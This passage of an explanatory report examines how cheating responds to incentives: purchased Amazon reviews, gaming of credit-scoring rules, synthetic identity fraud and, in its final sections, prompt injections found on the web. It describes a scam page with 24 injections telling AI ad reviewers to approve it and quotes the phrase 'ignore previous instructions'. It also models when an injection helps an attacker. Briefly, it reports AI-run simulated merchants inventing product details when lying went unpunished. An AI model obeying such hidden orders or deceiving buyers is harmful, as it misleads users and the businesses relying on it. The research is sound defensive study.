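Products whose sellers bought reviews had an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. This seems to conflict with the Yelp results, but earlier review-buying campaigns may have inflated the ratings. Sellers also tended to start buying reviews after several weeks of falling sales.

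### What a purchased review cost and earned

Most of the money in these deals goes round in a circle. The seller refunds the reviewer, and Amazon passes the purchase price back to the seller after deducting its commission. What the seller loses is the product itself, Amazon's commission, sales tax and the PayPal fee. He and colleagues put tax at 6.56% of the price, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8% or 15%, depending on the category. With the 8% commission and no extra cash payment, a review pays for itself if it generates at least this many additional sales:

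(1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08),

where m is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product.

The median product in the study sold for $24. If it cost $12 to make, one review cost the seller $16.19. Each additional sale to a genuine customer earned $10.08, so the seller needed 1.6 such sales to cover the cost of a review.

Estimating how many sales a review generated is harder. Average sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20 once a campaign began, but weekly reviews nearly doubled, from about six. The paid reviewers' own purchases could therefore account for the whole increase. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

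To separate these effects, He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than normal, mostly by targeting reviewers rather than products. Sellers who had just started campaigns gained few or no reviews from them. After matching products on age, ratings and number of reviews, the researchers compared 48 of these sellers' products with 987 whose campaigns began at other times.

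The luckier products gained about 10% more reviews. Their sales rank, where 1 is the best seller, ended up about 31% lower than if it had followed the unlucky group's. The paper gives 45.5%, which is how much higher the unlucky group's rank was. The unlucky sellers had presumably paid for purchases too, so this comparison should remove most of the effect of the reviewers' own orders.

A rough estimate of the return follows. The matched products had about 125 reviews each, so 10% is about 12 reviews. In the study's broader data, a 23% fall in rank went with the rise from 16 to 20 sales a week. By the same relationship, a 31% fall implies about six additional sales a week. If the effect lasted four weeks, 12 reviews produced 24 sales, or two per review. For a $24 product, that gives:

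| Production cost, as share of price | Cost of one review | Earned per additional sale | Sales needed to break even | Profit from two sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $23.39 | $2.88 | 8.1 | −$17.63 |
| 60% | $18.59 | $7.68 | 2.4 | −$3.23 |
| 50% | $16.19 | $10.08 | 1.6 | $3.97 |
| 30% | $11.39 | $14.88 | 0.8 | $18.37 |

These figures are very approximate. Statistical uncertainty in the rank estimate alone would allow anything from less than one sale per review to more than three. The calculation also leaves out punishment by Amazon and any benefit that lasted beyond four weeks.

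Even so, the production cost matters more than the exact return. If two products sell at the same price, the seller of the one that costs less to make has a stronger incentive to cheat, because each review costs less and each sale earns more. The product that costs less to make is also likely to be worse.

### After the buying stopped

After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' sales fell and average weekly ratings ended up lower than when the buying began. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it stopped. The new one-star reviews often used words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money". These results count against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews could work like advertising by helping good new products get noticed. If they had, genuine buyers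 should have kept rating the products highly.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews on the products in the study, so it could evidently identify many of the fakes. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. Counting every deletion as a failed attack would greatly understate the attackers' pass rate, because many of the deleted reviews had already helped sell the product.

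He and colleagues also found that Amazon removed few of the products and banned few of the sellers, and that the products kept their better positions in search results for at least two months after the campaigns ended. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) followed 16,000 products whose sellers offered rewards for reviews. Amazon delisted only 0.1% of them, or about 16, and sellers quickly replaced the reviews it removed. The expected penalty, F, was therefore close to zero for most sellers.

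### Does a larger reward cause more cheating?

The differences between sellers are consistent with cheating rising with the reward, but they don't prove it. A chain restaurant has less to gain from a fake review than an independent one, but it may have more to lose, because a scandal at one branch could hurt the others. Sellers who buy reviews when sales are falling might be responding to a larger reward, or they might be more willing to take risks. The mass deletion in March 2020 showed that fake reviews increase sales, but not that the prospect of more sales leads sellers to buy them.

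Nguyen similarly says that the earlier research motivates the incentives "without establishing the mechanism". Nguyen offers a mathematical model in which a platform gives a bonus, such as better placement, to sellers displaying the top rating. Some sellers can inflate their ratings more cheaply than others, so each increase in the bonus makes cheating worthwhile for a few more. Once the bonus is large enough, nearly everyone displays five stars, and buyers learn almost nothing from the rating. A 4.9 can then be a better sign of quality than a 5.0, because few cheats stop at 4.9. Buyers in the model understand this and discount the top rating, but sellers keep inflating their ratings because the bonus depends on the number rather than on what buyers believe.

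The model assumes that sellers respond to rewards, so it can't show that real ones do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu and Peng, 2026) changed the payoff, but only for simulated merchants run by AI models. These merchants freely made up product details when lying had no penalty, and did so much less once it reduced their sales. To test this convincingly on real sellers, a marketplace would need to randomly vary the value of a badge or a high rating and measure how many reviews sellers tried to buy. Counting only the fakes that the marketplace detected would repeat the problem with the Yelp data.

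There is better evidence that costs affect the type of cheating. A seller who wants to post a verified one-star review of a rival's product on Amazon has to pay the product's full price, and shares the benefit with all the rival's other competitors. He et al. therefore expected such attacks to be rare. A Yelp review doesn't require a purchase, and Luca and Zervas found that Yelp businesses with more competitors received more fake negative reviews.

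### What AI has changed so far

The most direct test of AI's effect comes from Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies. For *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) collected 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024. They looked at the weeks before and after ten dates when OpenAI cut prices or released new models. As a comparison group, they used reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience, because these are harder to fake.

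In the week after these dates, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. Trustpilot received about 8,000 unverified reviews a day, so if the shift applied equally to all of them, it would add about 27 one-star reviews a day. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies used AI to attack competitors.

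New models drove the effect, while price cuts alone did little. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The average Trustpilot review was 33 words long, so the text of a hundred reviews cost about a cent. A further price cut would probably have changed few people's decisions, but a better model might produce reviews that got past the filter.

The evidence for AI-written attacks is indirect, though. The total number of reviews didn't rise detectably, and the researchers couldn't see who wrote any of them. Unhappy customers may also have used the new models to write genuine complaints. The data also exclude the reviews Trustpilot removed, about 6% of those submitted. If its filter catches self-praise more easily than attacks on rivals, the fakes that remained would look more negative than the full set. The Yelp study had the opposite limitation, because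 it counted only the reviews the filter caught.

Both problems get worse as fakes improve. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could tell AI-written fake product reviews from real ones. Paid human reviewers were already hard to spot. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck, one of the researchers behind the Amazon study, pointed out that these reviewers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter. In that study, the reviews Amazon deleted were longer and had more photos than the ones it kept, whereas Yelp's filter tended to trust longer reviews. Amazon may have relied on other signs, such as a reviewer's history, which better writing wouldn't disguise.

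Cheap AI text has had a more visible effect on what sellers list. The number of books released each month on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI-written text, according to research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). The same paper describes a study of 14,419 self-published novels, in which books without AI text lost top sales ranks to books with substantial AI text, none of which disclosed it. Both findings depend on AI detectors, which vary in accuracy. An AI-written book isn't an attack in itself, since an accurate gatekeeper might approve it anyway, but the figures show that sellers produce far more when production costs less.

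The available figures on counterfeits and banned goods are mostly Amazon's own. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) describes how Amazon uses AI to check sellers' past performance, product images and descriptions. The company's counts of what it blocks can't show whether sellers of more profitable counterfeits try harder to get listed.

### How the four views fare

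The Amazon review market resembles spam in some ways. It has known prices, specialised recruiters and thousands of requests a day, and it was still busy in the months after the mass deletion. But one review cost a typical seller about $16, compared with a tiny fraction of a cent for a spam email, so sellers couldn't buy millions of reviews and hope that a few worked.

Herley's argument that attackers adopt only profitable methods explains this better. Buying reviews makes sense for sellers with high margins but little sense for those who keep only 20% of the price after production costs. Difficulty collecting money hardly limits these sellers, because the marketplace pays them.

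Cheap AI would have saved these sellers little, since most of their spending went on the product, fees and tax rather than on writing. Amazon's verification label adds the cost of a purchase to a fake review, and better text can't avoid that cost. AI could help much more on sites that accept reviews without a purchase, and the Trustpilot results tentatively suggest that it has.

Buying reviews stayed profitable because Amazon, which could recognise many of the fakes, removed them too late to prevent the sales and rarely punished the sellers. Amazon has a financial reason to hesitate, though the delay doesn't prove that it was protecting its revenue, since investigations take time. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) simulates different policies and finds that fake reviews shift sales from honest to dishonest sellers and ultimately harm the platform. But in the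 short run, quietly removing fakes costs the platform more revenue than any other policy considered, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The most profitable strategy in the model is to convince the public that the platform polices fakes strictly, while blocking only enough of them to make that believable.

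## How borrowers respond to rewards and costs: evidence from lending

Some of the things that raise a credit score also make a person more likely to repay, whereas a purchased review makes a product look better without improving it. A lender that treated every change in an applicant's file as an attack would turn away people who had become better borrowers.

### Three ways to look like a better borrower

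Some applicants become more creditworthy by paying off debts, no longer missing bills or building up savings, and in return they get a loan, a lower interest rate or a higher limit. The lender gains too, because fewer of them default. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* examines when a scoring rule can steer people towards this kind of effort instead of gaming. If any reasonable rule can do so, a simple one that adds up points for each feature can too. The lender still has to award points for behaviour it wants, such as paying on time, because points for having several accounts would encourage people to open accounts.

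Other applicants change what the lender sees without becoming a better or worse risk. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that even creditworthy Americans routinely open a certain number of credit lines within a certain time to raise their scores. This breaks no rule and can earn them the same rewards as real improvement. As with résumé keywords, this is an attack only when the applicant doesn't deserve approval. But if enough people do it, the score becomes less informative, and the lender may demand a higher one from everybody.

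It can be hard to tell borrowers who have become safer from those who only appear safer. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for larger loans was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile money accounts. Keeping savings in the account makes a borrower safer, but a borrower can also raise the balance by borrowing from a friend for a week, which doesn't reduce the lender's risk.

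Fraudsters forge documents, use someone else's identity or invent a person. They don't intend to repay, so a $7,600 loan is worth close to $7,600 to them and much less to an honest borrower, who has to repay it with interest. Someone who cheats under their own name can usually do so only until the unpaid loans appear on their credit record, but a fraud ring can start again with another identity.

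### When changing an application pays

Computer scientists call the lender's problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which the lender publishes its rule and each applicant may then change their features at a cost. The applicant adopts the least costly set of features that the rule accepts, provided it costs less than approval is worth. The lender anticipates this, so it tries to choose a rule that will still judge applicants correctly by their original features. In the paper's example, a school discovers that children from homes with many books do well, so parents fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

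Suppose people are worth lending to if their original score is at least 600. A loan is worth $2,000 to the borrower, and each extra point costs $50 but doesn't change the chance of repayment. An applicant can then justify buying up to 40 points. If the cut-off is 600, anyone who starts at 560 or above can pass, although someone at exactly 560 only breaks even.

A lender that expects this can move the cut-off to 640. Only people who started at 600 or above can now justify the cost of passing, so the lender's decisions are accurate again. But an honest applicant at 610 has to buy 30 points, which costs $1,500:

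| Original score | Cut-off of 600 | Cut-off of 620 | Cut-off of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | Pays $1,500 and passes | Fails | Fails |
| 590 | Pays $500 and passes | Pays $1,500 and passes | Fails |
| 610 | Passes | Pays $500 and passes | Pays $1,500 and passes |
| 630 | Passes | Passes | Pays $500 and passes |
| 650 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The higher cut-off works this well only because everyone in the example knows the rule and pays the same price per point. If some applicants can get points for $25 each, one who starts at 570 can reach 640 for $1,750 and pass again, and the lender refuses an honest applicant at 610 who doesn't know how to raise a score. No single cut-off can then separate good borrowers from bad ones.

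Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs follow a fairly simple pattern, but proved that the general problem is computationally intractable. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. But the gaming was simulated, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

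### The burden on honest applicants

Milli and colleagues define the "social burden" as the average amount that people who deserve approval would have to spend to get it. If deserving applicants in the example had scores spread evenly from 600 to 700, 40% of them would have to buy points to reach a cut-off of 640, at an average cost of $1,000 per buyer. The social burden would be $400 per deserving applicant, compared with nothing at a cut-off of 600.

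The researchers proved that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, any cut-off that makes a lender's decisions more accurate after gaming also increases the burden. The most accurate cut-off is therefore the most burdensome one that a sensible lender would consider. A lender that cared about applicants might settle for 620, which lets in some bad risks but costs the applicant at 610 only $500.

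The burden also falls unequally. Someone who pays $75 a point would need $2,250 to get from 610 to 640. That is more than the loan is worth, so a creditworthy person gives up and the lender loses a good customer. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among people who had repaid their debts, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the cut-off therefore widened the gap in burden between the two groups, even if each point cost everyone the same. The researchers assumed a cost per point rather than measuring one, so they could show the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

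A lender can also reduce the applicant's incentive to lie without moving the cut-off. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as the missing lever. Suppose the lender audits one applicant in five, cancels the loan of anyone who has lied and charges them $2,000. The expected gain from lying falls from $2,000 to $1,200, which justifies buying only 24 points instead of 40. With the cut-off still at 600, an applicant must now start at 576 or above for lying to be worthwhile, and the honest applicant at 610 pays nothing. This works against forged payslips, but a lender can hardly punish someone for opening a credit card.

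### What Kenyan phone users did for small rewards

These calculations depend on what it costs people to change their features, which lenders rarely know. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this cost in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The first published results appeared in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Many lenders in Kenya judge applicants by how they use their phones, and 27% of adults had a loan of this kind at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them accordingly.

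In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, so the researchers could see how each person normally used their phone. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The change from normal use showed how hard that behaviour was to manipulate.

To turn these responses into costs, the researchers assumed that small changes are easy and that each further change is harder. In their model, changing a weekly count by Δ costs

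½ × C × Δ² cents,

where C is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. Each additional unit then costs about CΔ. Someone who receives β cents per unit should keep going until CΔ = β, so the total change is β/C. The estimates for a participant without advanced technical skills imply the following:

| Behaviour | C | Weekly increase if each one earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
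| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People made the largest changes to behaviours that were easy to change. They could send more texts by themselves, but they needed other people's help to receive texts from more contacts. Complicated measures, such as the day-to-day variation in the number of texts, were even harder to manipulate. The estimates for individual behaviours are imprecise, but responses rose roughly in proportion to the payment, consistent with the model's assumption. People responded less to penalties than to rewards.

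Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier to manipulate their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

This variation causes much of a scoring rule's loss of accuracy. If everybody sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could adjust for the change and still rank people correctly. But if one person sends 8 fewer and another with the same income sends 16 fewer, the rule predicts different incomes for them because they differ in their ability to game it.

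### What happened when people knew the rule

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use made them look like a particular type of person, such as a high earner. The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and added 0.065 cents for each text received. Some participants saw the formula and an earnings calculator, while others saw only the goal.

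The rule rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. On average, people who didn't know the rule did the opposite, while those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls a week and sent about 17 fewer texts. Any of these changes could be due to chance, but across all the goals, 75% of the estimated responses went in the rewarded direction when people knew the rule, compared with 39% when they didn't.

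At the ordinary rule's rates, the changes made by people who saw the formula would have earned them about 15 cents. Participants could receive up to $10, but they stood to gain far less than that by gaming, because most of the payment didn't depend on changing anything. If the response was real, people went to some trouble for very little money, although some may have enjoyed the challenge.

The researchers then tested a rule that anticipated manipulation. For income, it reduced the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and ignored texts received. It deducted 0.121 cents for each evening text instead, and slightly reduced the reward for calls. They measured each rule's typical error, which is roughly how far the payments were from what people's true characteristics would have earned them. Across all the goals, the errors were:

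| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Disclosing the adjusted rule instead produced an error only 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary rule when kept secret. A lender could therefore explain its decisions to applicants and lose much less accuracy than it might expect. For the income goal alone, the adjusted rule's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

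Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in participants' incomes, which made the experiment a difficult test. A lender with repayment histories would start with better information. However, participants had only a week to work on each challenge, which made the test easier. The researchers' model predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error to $7.78, far above the $4.64 they observed. Even within the same experiment, then, people's responses to payments for single behaviours were a poor guide to how much they would exploit a full scoring rule.

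The results also complicate the advice to retrain models regularly. In one simulation, the retrained model alternately dropped and restored its most useful input, the same endless cycle as in the spam-filter game. Based on estimates from the Kenyan data, about four rounds of retraining did nearly as well as the adjusted rule, but further rounds made the decisions worse. A lender that retrains its model should therefore also estimate which inputs people will change next. Asking people to guess the costs of manipulation is a poor substitute for measuring them in an experiment. In a survey of 171 people, the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

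### Invented borrowers and forged evidence

The researchers knew the identity of each participant in Nairobi, but criminals can do much more damage by posing as other people. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Secrecy had confused the experiment's participants, but it didn't stop someone with enough time and money at stake from learning the lender's rule by testing it.

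Synthetic identities are a more established version of the same fraud. Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge* reports a Federal Reserve estimate that they cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, with an average unpaid balance of $15,000. That implies about 400,000 cases. A fraudster can start with a credit card in an invented name and build a respectable credit history before taking the money. Mike Timoney, a payments-fraud expert at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, has discussed the role of credit cards in constructing fake identities, according to Payments Dive.

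More recent estimates differ more than tenfold. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) puts 2023 losses above $35 billion, but the figure comes from FiVerity, an anti-fraud company. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* puts 2025 losses on US unsecured credit at $2.94 billion, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, based on research by Datos Insights and Mitek Systems, which sells identity checks.

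These numbers don't form a single trend because they measure different things. The 2025 estimate covers only unsecured credit, which excludes mortgages and car loans. Treating the numbers as one series would show losses rising almost sixfold between 2016 and 2023, then falling by more than 90% in two years. Synthetic identity fraud is also unusually hard to count. The borrower is invented, so nobody reports a stolen identity, and a lender can easily mistake the loss for an ordinary unpaid debt. The FBI's complaint figures would miss most of these cases for the same reason.

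The Mitek and Datos figures are at least comparable with each other, and they imply growth of about 10% a year before adjusting for inflation. That is substantial, but figures for only two years aren't enough to tell whether AI sped it up.

Central banks expect AI to make synthetic identity fraud worse. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* warns that fraudsters can automate the creation of synthetic identities and produce supporting material that makes them look authentic. It also warns, without measuring the effect, that financial institutions "face the potential for increased losses". In the Boston Fed's *Synthetic identity fraud*, Timoney says AI is also one of the best tools for stopping these criminals. Lenders seem to agree. According to the Federal Reserve, 76% of institutions in a 2025 survey by the consultancy KPMG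 considered fraud-related uses their most valuable opportunity for generative AI.

Trade publications describe what AI-assisted applications may look like. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026) reports that lenders face machine-generated applicants designed to look perfect to automated credit models. Dritsoula and colleagues' model predicts this kind of imitation. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* describes a fraudster who used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank. If this is accurate, a method that beats an identity check can work repeatedly at the same bank. But the story comes from the founder of Cyberette, whose business is related to the threat, and opening accounts doesn't show that the fraudster obtained any loans.

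AI may also be changing who commits fraud. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by Socure, an identity-verification company, which suggests that more consumers are trying fraud and that many use genuine identities. Checking that an applicant is a real person would do little to stop them. There could be many of these fraudsters without each making much money, because each has only one genuine identity to use. The research is worth following up, but Socure sells protection against the problem it describes.

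Account takeovers, scams and stolen credentials are the main drivers of payment fraud, according to a Federal Reserve study covered in PYMNTS's *Fed Report Puts Banks on Alert Over Rising Fraud Threats*. Criminals who can take over a real customer's account don't need to create a synthetic identity, so synthetic identities are not necessarily the largest threat to banks.

### From 15 cents to $15,000

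The Kenyan experiment is good evidence about which inputs people will manipulate. Participants changed the inputs that were easiest to change first, and they responded more accurately when they knew the rule. Lenders should expect the same of borrowers, and probably of fraudsters. If an uploaded payslip is easier to falsify than a record sent directly by an employer, forged payslips will be more common than forged employer records.

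The size of the response is a much worse guide. The average unpaid balance on a synthetic identity in 2016 was about 100,000 times the 15 cents that participants might have gained by gaming the income rule. The cost formula stops making sense even before such extremes. It predicts that someone who earns $1 per text would send about 2,900 extra texts a week. At that price, a person would write a program or pay someone else to send them, and the cost of each additional text would stop rising.

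Evidence suggests that people become more organised when the stakes are larger. The 2020 paper by Björkegren and colleagues cites a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that determined who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Those officials could alter many families' records, whereas each Kenyan participant could change only their own behaviour.

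Forgery also costs less than gaming when the required score increase is large enough, because its cost doesn't depend on the score. In the earlier example, an applicant paid $50 for each additional point. Suppose a forger can produce a complete application for $1,000, whether it shows a score of 600 or 640. If the forger can keep a $7,600 loan and faces no penalty, forgery is profitable when more than about 13% of applications succeed. Raising the cut-off from 600 to 640 doesn't increase the forger's costs, but the honest applicant at 610 must spend $1,500 to qualify. If AI halved the forger's cost, the break-even pass rate would fall below 7%.

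A higher cut-off works better against fraudsters who build a real payment history for a synthetic identity than against those who forge files, because building that history up to a higher score takes longer and requires more payments. To catch forged files, the lender has to check whether the documents and the person are real.

A lender could measure how fraud responds to rewards by randomly varying the amount it offers to new customers. Honest people may also default more often on larger loans, so an increase in unpaid debt wouldn't be enough to show that fraud had increased. The lender would need to investigate the borrowers who never made a payment and count how many used a false identity at each loan size. To see whether larger loans attract more attempts, it would also have to advertise the different amounts to separate groups in advance, because an offer that fraudsters see only after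 applying can't affect their decision to apply.

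## Do attacks become more sophisticated? Evidence from ads, web pages and email

The phone users in Nairobi changed whatever was easiest to change, and the criminals in Allodi's study preferred old, cheap software exploits that still worked. If people who attack AI gatekeepers behave the same way, their methods will become more advanced only where simple ones stop working. A gatekeeper that lets crude attacks through will then receive mostly crude attacks, even if researchers have published cleverer methods.

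Prompt injection is a good test of whether attacks become more sophisticated. Researchers have demonstrated elaborate versions, and since 2024 several teams have searched the web for the versions people actually use.

### Job seekers tried it before scammers did

In 2024, the security company Kaspersky used public search engines, its own collection of scam pages and its email database to look for well-known phrases that tell an AI model to disregard its instructions. It found just under a thousand pages with the wording, and some of those were not injections. Kaspersky published the results on its research site, Securelist, as *Indirect prompt injection in the real world*.

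The real injections came from four groups. Job seekers told AI recruiters to recommend them, companies promoted their products to AI search tools, artists and others protested against AI, and social media users taunted accounts they took for bots. Kaspersky saw "active use" only in recruitment. It found no malicious injections in spam emails or scam pages, and it treated even the commands to delete files as jokes.

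Scammers were absent even though they had more money at stake than most of these people, possibly because they saw no AI to attack. An injection has no effect on a filter that only counts words or checks the sender's address, whereas job seekers had good reason to believe that AI was reading their résumés.

### A scam page with 24 injections

By December 2025, at least one scammer was trying to trick AI ad reviewers. *Fooling AI Agents*, published by Unit 42 in March 2026, describes a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 injections telling any AI system reviewing the ad to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind.

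Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad-checking system in actual use, although a heading in the article calls this case a "bypass" and many retellings describe a successful attack.

Unit 42 considers the page more sophisticated than earlier injections because it combined so many methods. Whoever built it labelled the methods in the page's code, as if working through a list. Using so many methods could also be a sign of ignorance, since an attacker who can't tell from a refusal which method failed may include them all.

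The page was also unusual. About 76% of the pages where Unit 42 detected injections had only one. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI model produce irrelevant output. Attempts to get harmful content past an AI moderator made up 9.5% according to the article's text, but 5.5% according to its chart.

### More malicious pages, but few advanced ones

In April 2026, Google examined how widely malicious actors were using prompt injection. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive supplied 2–3 billion pages a month but no social media.

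Google found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, text meant to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance for those agents, and some malicious attacks. The attack methods that security researchers had published in 2025 were largely missing. Google concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale", in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

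The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year. But Google didn't estimate how common injections were on the web as a whole, so the growth may have started from a very small number. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to increase as AI agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. In the profit formula, more capable agents raise the gain and automation lowers the cost per attempt.

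### What 1.2 billion web addresses contained

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases, then checked the matches and excluded those such as tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

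Most people had copied or slightly altered somebody else's wording. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most popular one, which told the model to return random numbers, accounted for 23%. Few of the authors seem to have been after money:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing text or personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 |
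| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some injections had several aims. Only 48 promoted a job candidate, and the researchers list no category for getting an ad approved. Far more came from people defending themselves against AI, including website owners who hid instructions for bots to follow where human visitors would not see them. Some employers hid such instructions in application forms to catch applicants who had an AI agent fill out the form.

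The people who wrote the injections hadn't updated them much either. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Someone making a protest could leave an injection alone, but someone who needed it to keep working against newer models would presumably have had to revise it.

### Crude attacks are the easiest to find

Kaspersky, Google, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for known wording, which makes attacks look cruder than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright. But many of their search phrases were versions of "ignore previous instructions", so they would probably have missed injections that used subtler persuasion. They acknowledge that they could also have missed disguised text, other languages, instructions inside images, and pages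 that show an injection only to selected AI agents, so they call their total a lower bound.

The bias can also hide growth. Suppose the web contains 1,000 crude injections and 200 advanced ones, and a search finds 90% of the crude ones but only 10% of the advanced ones. It finds 900 crude injections and 20 advanced ones, so advanced injections appear to be 2% of the total when they are really 17%. If the number of advanced injections then doubles, the search finds 940 injections instead of 920, a rise of 2%, when the true total has risen by 17%.

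The searches are therefore good evidence that crude injections are common among those on public pages, but only weak evidence that advanced ones are rare. The absence of scammers from Kaspersky's results is a little more informative, because beginners would probably have started with the standard phrases. Unit 42 found its scammer despite the disguised text, but nobody knows how many similar pages it missed.

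### When a hidden order helps the attacker

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether injections work. They took 100 different injections, each on its original web page, and asked 13 AI models to summarise the page. Each model saw each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, which doesn't show that the instruction was hidden from human readers.

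Some of the other low rates are misleading, because the models failed to produce a usable summary for about a quarter of the longest inputs. The task also differs from a gatekeeper's, and many of the injections asked for nonsense rather than approval. Still, the trials measured how often a model notices an injection and mentions it, which an attacker has to worry about.

Suppose a dishonest submission normally passes with probability p. With an injection added, the model obeys and approves it with probability f, and notices the trick and rejects it with probability d. Otherwise it decides as it would have done anyway. The new pass rate is f + (1 − f − d)p, which is higher than p only when

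p < f/(f + d).

The trial results can stand in for f and d:

| Type of model | Obeyed (f) | Noticed (d) | Injection helps if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.2% | 4.8% | 47% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 20.7% | 2.8% |
| Large | 1.2% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Closed-source, such as GPT | 0.6% | 25.1% | 2.4% |

An ad that would pass a closed-source model 10% of the time passes only about 8% of the time with an injection. Injections should therefore appeal mainly to people whose submissions would almost certainly fail without them, while a scammer with a reasonably good disguise should avoid them. Adding 24 injections may not improve the odds, since each one is another chance to get caught. A company that uses a small model to save money could make injections worthwhile for nearly half of its attackers, if their pass rates were spread evenly.

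This calculation assumes that the company rejects anything in which the model notices an injection. Models don't always do this on their own, and in six trials a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. But automatic rejection would also catch honest businesses, because thousands of the injections in the study were meant to protect text or personal details from AI. The gatekeeper therefore has to distinguish hidden orders to approve an ad, which are strong evidence of dishonesty, from orders not to copy the page, which are not.

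### AI filters for email

An attacker could use the same trick on email by hiding text in a phishing message that instructs an AI filter to label the message benign. Kaspersky's 2024 search is reassuring about attacks up to that point, but it can't rule out later ones. The one newsletter injection it quotes was an obvious joke instructing AI email summarisers to praise the newsletter.

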